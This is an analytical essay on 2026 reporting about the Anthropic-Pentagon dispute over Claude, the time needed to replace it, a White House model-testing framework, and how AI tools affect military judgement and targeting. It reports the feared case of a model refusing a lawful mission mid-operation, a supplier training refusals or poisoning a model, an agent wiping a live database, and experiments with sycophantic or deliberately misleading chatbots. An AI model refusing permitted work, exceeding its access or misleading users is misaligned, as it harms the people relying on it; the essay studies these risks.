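### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon feared

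Michael told the investors that Anthropic was the only one of the four still holding out. Tucker described the dispute in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, published by Defense One on 26 February, the day before a Pentagon deadline for the company to give in.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. He argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses go beyond what current technology can "safely and reliably do". According to Tucker's sources, company executives said they could not guarantee that their models would perform safely in lethal autonomous operations without meaningful human supervision.

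The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department wanted only to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", and called the idea that it sought mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons a false narrative "peddled by leftists in the media". Michael's objection was more practical: troops might be relying on Claude in the middle of a mission when the model detects what they are doing and stops. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said. Many officers would share the underlying principle that the military, not its suppliers, decides how to use what it buys.

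The two sides could disagree even if the Pentagon wanted neither of the things Anthropic ruled out, because Parnell was describing the department's intentions, while Amodei was asking for limits that would hold if those intentions changed. Tucker notes at the end of the story that the Pentagon has set policy limits on autonomous weapons, but Congress has not put any into law. A contract for any lawful use therefore leaves the department free to loosen its own policy later. The surveillance limit matters for a similar reason, since Tucker's article on Washington had described how much data agencies can already collect legally.

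Michael's scenario also confuses the terms of a contract with the behaviour of a model. A usage limit in a contract gives the supplier grounds to object or end the deal, but it does not make software stop in mid-mission. A model stops because its training leads it to refuse a request or because it fails, and either could happen even if its maker had agreed to every lawful use. The Pentagon would therefore need to test for refusals whichever company it chose. Still, the worry about Anthropic in particular had some basis, because a supplier that objects to certain missions has a motive to train its next model to refuse them, and the customer may not find out until it needs the model for such a mission.

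Tucker's subheading for this part, "Breaking up for the wrong reasons", comes close to taking a side, but his reporting is more balanced. He quotes both sides' arguments at length and notes that Anthropic had weakened its own safety commitments two days earlier, replacing firm promises with "nonbinding but publicly declared targets". A defence official told Defense One that Hegseth would "not hesitate" to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to use Claude without the company's permission. Parnell threatened instead to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

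### How long replacing Claude would take

Claude was one of two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only frontier model. A defence official told Defense One this was because Claude was the easiest to install on cloud systems from AWS, the largest supplier of the Pentagon's warfighting cloud. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft, and xAI with Oracle. Moving a model from one company's systems to another's can undo months of work.

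After installing a rival model, operators would have to change how they feed data into it, work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, and check that the new model did what the military expected. That check takes time because two models can answer the same request differently, so Claude's test results reveal little about how Gemini would perform. The Pentagon did not know how much work the switch would take and was reportedly asking its commands how heavily they relied on Anthropic.

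Tucker writes in his opening paragraph that it could be "three months or even longer" before the military regained a tool as powerful on its classified networks. Later, his sources say that replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer. The first estimate may refer to getting another model onto the network and the second to rebuilding everything that depended on Claude, but Tucker does not explain. "Months" in the headline covers both, and a reader planning a budget would need to know which applies.

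The sources may have had an interest in giving a long estimate. Tucker calls them people familiar with the fight and does not identify their employers. They also told him that Anthropic had been willing to make accommodations, which suggests that at least some were close to the company, and a long estimate improved its bargaining position. The more hopeful forecast, that staff would have more frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer, came from a defence official with the opposite incentive.

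Other reporting supports the claim that the military depended on Claude. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon carried out its threat when the deadline passed, and a day later reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran, according to WBUR. Fortune's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) relayed Michael's account of a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become.

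The three-month estimate held up reasonably well for signing deals, but the twelve-month estimate better fits the removal of Claude. By May the Pentagon had reached deals with eight companies, which Michael called a "counterstatement" to the dispute, adding that his department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model" (Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026)). The companies accepted "lawful operational use" and the deals covered classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Signing the deals did not mean the companies' models were already working for the Pentagon, however. In late September, seven months after the designation, the Associated Press still described the removal of Claude as something the Pentagon could "continue",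 though the lawsuits may have slowed the work.

The defence official's forecast was too optimistic, as Grok and ChatGPT did not arrive on GenAI.mil until 31 August, when summer was nearly over. Tucker also covered ChatGPT's arrival. According to the line under that headline in Nextgov's archive, it was the result of "months of security testing" and the approval covered only unclassified work. ChatGPT therefore could not do what Claude had been doing on classified networks.

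### Where the dispute stands

Two federal courts have reached opposite results. In late August a judge in Northern California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Nextgov). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

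The majority's reasoning is close to the objection Tucker had reported in February. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. Katsas saw the danger in what the company might do, whereas Michael had described a model that stops by itself. Katsas's argument is sounder because it gives a reason to distrust one supplier rather than all of them.

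The rest of the government has been less hostile to Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". Michael then said the designation still stood (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Congress has begun to consider the gap described at the end of Tucker's February story. A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting on the commercial frontier models the Pentagon uses, but its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

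### The White House's unpublished framework

The White House, like the Pentagon, is setting terms for AI companies. An executive order of 2 June required it to create a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Tucker covered the framework on 5 August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), after Axios had published most of the known details.

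Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that companies would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the White House's framework was supposed to settle confidentiality, security and which "trusted partners" would also get early access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and leaves out open models (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)), so a dangerous model would escape testing if its maker let anyone download it.

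Tucker connected the framework with government business. The line under the headline describes lawmakers attacking an "ad-hoc" AI strategy and technology companies pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, had reported similar criticism from Congress for Fortune the day before, but the point about contracts is especially useful to Defense One's readers. After watching the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, a company that sells to the government may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

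The headline is less careful because it calls the safety measures "secret", which is a formal classification level in defence. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for covering a model, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defense One's sister site, Government Executive, reprinted Tucker's story two days later with a milder headline and subheading. The new headline, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), omits the word "secret" and the reference to models breaking free. The subheading still says that many details remain confidential, but no longer mentions Congress or the contracts.

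Later events have supported the concern about secrecy, though not the word used for it. At the August meeting the White House did not let companies scan or photograph the final text, so they have had to work largely from memory. The text contains no process for reporting incidents to the public (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Semafor, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text in September.

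## What AI tools do to military judgement

In a March 2026 story for Defense One, *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots; it's worse human judgement*, Tucker argues that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction, and that the debate over lethal autonomy obscures this deeper danger. People who rely heavily on language models reason less for themselves. War adds pressure, because after about two weeks of fighting a force has worked through its prepared targets and commanders demand more. Tucker writes that there is "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is trying to keep its users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects them.

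The two dangers are more closely connected than the headline suggests. Directive 3000.09 relies on human judgement as the safeguard on autonomous weapons, and officials cite the same safeguard for AI that only recommends targets. If the tools make people's judgement worse, that safeguard weakens even when a person approves every strike.

Tucker's account of the demand for targets comes from an unnamed former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* supports it, describing an Air Force goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, spending five minutes on each target would require more than 80 reviewers working without a break.

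The claim about monitoring is weaker, because the same official said only that "maybe that hasn't been put in place". Army researchers do run regular experiments in which soldiers plan operations using a tool called COA-GPT, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. But the stated purpose is to improve the tool and how soldiers work with it, not to check whether planners lose skill.

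Tucker quotes two officials by name. Adm. Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that people need to be able to critique what AI shows them and "to be sure you are not fooled". He was recommending a precaution and cited no evidence that officers' judgement had got worse. Tucker quotes the second official, Emil Michael, to show that the Pentagon knows of "at least some dimensions of the problem". But Michael was worried about a rogue developer poisoning a model, a supplier problem that would remain even if every user thought clearly.

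In the story's most important new disclosure, an Anthropic official said the company's chief worry was that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. Validation would mean running the model on cases with known answers and counting the targets it missed or wrongly included. Anthropic also could not see how the military was using Claude, and its officials learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the 3 January raid into Venezuela. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to distance itself from lethal operations, but few companies volunteer that a customer is using their product for something they never tested.

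### The paper on uniform thinking

Tucker supports the claim that language models make people think alike by citing "an Air Force Research Laboratory paper" in "the journal Cell". He names the wrong journal, and his description of the paper is misleading. The paper, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a Cell Press journal, which labelled it "Opinion". All three authors work at the University of Southern California, but Tucker's readers could easily take the paper for the Air Force's own research on its own people.

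Sourati and colleagues reviewed other people's research and ran no experiment of their own. In one study they cite, ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas varied less in meaning. In another, Indian participants who wrote about subjects such as food with a model's help produced essays closer to those of Americans. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on memory and reasoning as an open question, because researchers have not followed users over time. Dehghani told Tucker by email that models can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that catches rare exceptions. This is a reasonable hypothesis about intelligence work, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of writing and thinking.

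A loss of variety would matter most in a headquarters where commanders treat agreement as evidence. A commander has good reason to believe three analysts who independently conclude that a building is a command post. But if all three drafted their assessments with the same model, the commander may have received one opinion three times. An essay from the Belfer Center argues, by contrast, that AI agents could reduce groupthink and favour-chasing among planners. A model's output may well include something that a junior officer would be afraid to say, but it is likely to be much the same in every headquarters.

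### Cognitive surrender

The phrase "cognitive surrender" comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) and means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The two Wharton School researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the obvious answer is ten.

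In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with ChatGPT got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about four times in five. People with ChatGPT were 77 percent confident on average, against 65 percent for people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

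Tucker writes that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Shaw and Nave did not test that, because they did not tell participants which answers were wrong. The difference matters for training, because officers who fail to notice bad advice need practice at catching errors rather than the discipline to reject advice they know is bad. Such practice seems to help. In the third experiment, people rejected 42 percent of wrong advice, up from 20 percent, when they received immediate feedback and small payments for correct answers. Tucker also says that people spend "less and less time" checking results, but the experiments covered single sessions and could not show a decline over months of use.

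He also leaves out the benefit of using AI. In the first experiment, people gained 25 points when the AI was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. On those figures, access to AI would raise the average score if the AI were right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming people used it in the same way. But the average score is a poor guide to targeting, where right answers do not make up for a wrong one that kills a family.

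### Examples that fit the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people recruited online played a guessing game. Each saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule, rated their confidence, and then received new sets of numbers from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the people whose chatbot behaved normally, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those whose chatbot used a prepared list of random even numbers. Over three rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second.

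The Princeton researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a player thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that one in twenty random sets of even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot shows 8-10-12 as a random draw, the player should now favour the narrower rule by 20 to 1, because far fewer sets fit it. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the player's guess, it would have shown the same set under either rule, so the odds should stay even. A perfectly logical player who doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples will therefore become more certain without learning anything.

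Tucker quotes the paper's conclusion accurately but blames "the way LLMs speak to users", when the cause is which examples the models give them. People whose chatbot was told to flatter them found the rule 11.8 percent of the time, no worse than people using the normal version. An intelligence officer who suspects that a convoy carries missiles may tell a model to be blunt and still get only the reports that fit the suspicion. Asking for the reports that count against it would be a better precaution.

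### From volunteers to officers

Neither experiment was designed to study officers, and Batista and Griffiths note that their game was abstract and had low stakes. Players spent about five minutes on it and earned $1.10. Officers have training, procedures and colleagues who may object. They may also be harder to persuade. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help.

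But training does not remove the problem. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members, after their system identified it as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew's trust in the system was one of several causes, as investigators also blamed the firing rules and other technical faults.

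Combat also resembles the harder versions of the Wharton experiments. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Of these, the people who used the AI at least twice got 71 percent right when its advice was good and 12 percent when it was bad. Immediate feedback helped people in the third experiment, but it is scarce in war, where an officer may wait weeks to learn who was in a building, or never find out.

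The effect on officers probably runs in the same direction, though nobody can say how large it is. Even a small effect would matter at the Pentagon's scale, since GenAI.mil has reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). One easy precaution would be to have analysts write down their own view before they open the model. Time (2026) described research in which people with enough time did worse if they used AI early, but engaged more deeply with opposing views if they used it after thinking the problem through.

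### Target options "within seconds"

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the projects in its January strategy. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The main contractors are Lumbra, a newer company led by veterans, and Palantir, which supplies the technology behind the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven already marks possible targets on live video with a yellow box and lets the operator compare the weapons available to strike them.

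According to the press release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", although Hegseth's January memo had described a project extending to "kill chain execution". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quoted that assurance and reported doubts about agents in general, but did not address how the tool would choose which options to show. A commander who picks one of three targets is choosing only among the options the software has selected, much as the Princeton chatbot determined which numbers its players saw.

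The article's most technical objection comes from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys. (Defense One wrongly calls him a former chief executive of SAP, where he was chief technology officer.) A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, the short piece of text it reads or writes. By the time-hierarchy theorem, a basic result in computer science, some problems need more steps than any given limit allows, and a model cannot work out such a problem in too few tokens. Defense One overstates the consequence when it concludes that there is "no way" to stop the model from making something up, because a model can decline to answer, or an agent can pass the calculation to ordinary software. The theorem also doesn't show that finding a missile launcher is one of these problems.

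Illia Pashkov, who runs a company called SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, has seen agents do weeks of analysis in an afternoon, but he also cited a company whose agent wiped a live database. He thinks the danger is a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for them. An unnamed Defense Department official outside the programme described enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but admitted that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge.

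In an Air Force exercise, human staff wrote three strike plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the humans took to write their three. The AI tools therefore save time only if officers can check the plans quickly or decide not to check them.

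According to Lawfare, an apparent American strike during the war with Iran hit an elementary school and killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Some observers speculated that Claude was to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites press reports that point to outdated target databases and underfunded human review, when American forces were hitting more than 3,000 targets within days. An agent that searches an outdated database faster will only repeat its errors sooner. But some targeting experts reasonably want more automation, because software could compare each target with public maps and flag a school for a person to examine.

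By November, Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik was saying that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Agent Network is meant to turn findings into options, which depends partly on the kind of analysis that Damchik thinks still needs people.

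### Ninety percent sure, 25 percent right

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, reports Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers had trained it on images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 percent confidence, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

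Suppose the program flags 100 objects as missiles at 90 percent confidence, but only 25 are missiles. The operator expects ten mistakes and gets 75. If the unit double-checks only objects flagged below 80 percent, it checks none of these. A second source doesn't fully solve the problem. Say a radar gives a positive signal four times as often for a real missile as for anything else. An operator who believes the 90 percent starts with odds of 9 to 1, and a positive signal raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. Starting from the true 25 percent, the same signal raises the odds only to 4 to 3, or about 57 percent.

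The article reports one general's spoken summary of one test and gives no sample size, so the figures are weak evidence about other systems and no evidence about today's. In 2026, a Military Times article still repeated them as accuracy "in real conditions", though they came from a test the program failed.

### If people are too slow

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, make the strongest case against relying on human judgement. They expect fast, AI-driven combat to give people more decisions than they can handle, causing delays that officers will improvise to clear. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Human control would then be largely an illusion. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, an AI system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, described spending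 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Hill and Gerras conclude that AI that can kill without human intervention is probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a human.

People also make terrible targeting errors without AI. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare. Tucker's story would have been stronger if it had compared AI-assisted judgement with this record instead of implying that judgement was sound before AI.

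Hill and Gerras agree with Tucker that people under pressure will defer to machines, but their remedy does not follow, because showing that people may fail does not show that machines would succeed. Without an operator, Simpson's program would have been wrong three times in four, with nobody to object. Lavender, their best example, also fits their theory poorly. In missile defence, the enemy sets the pace and may leave only seconds for a decision. The officers using Lavender were working through a list, with another 36,000 targets waiting by one officer's account, and their own commanders could have slowed the pace.

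In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Kahn (2025) takes a position between the two. Like Tucker, she thinks the main danger is how people use AI, and she calls the "human-in-the-loop" a false comfort. But she regards handing mental work to machines as normal and often wise. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, for example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to stay off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible.

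Engineers can test the computer thoroughly against a launch, which follows much the same course each time, but not against a list of targets in an unfamiliar city. Kahn proposes rigorous testing and training for the people who use these systems, which she thinks armed forces can do better than companies because they control their users. An essay from the Modern War Institute puts even more weight on design, arguing that human oversight during use cannot reliably make up for a badly built system. Both approaches need testers, but Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in 2025.
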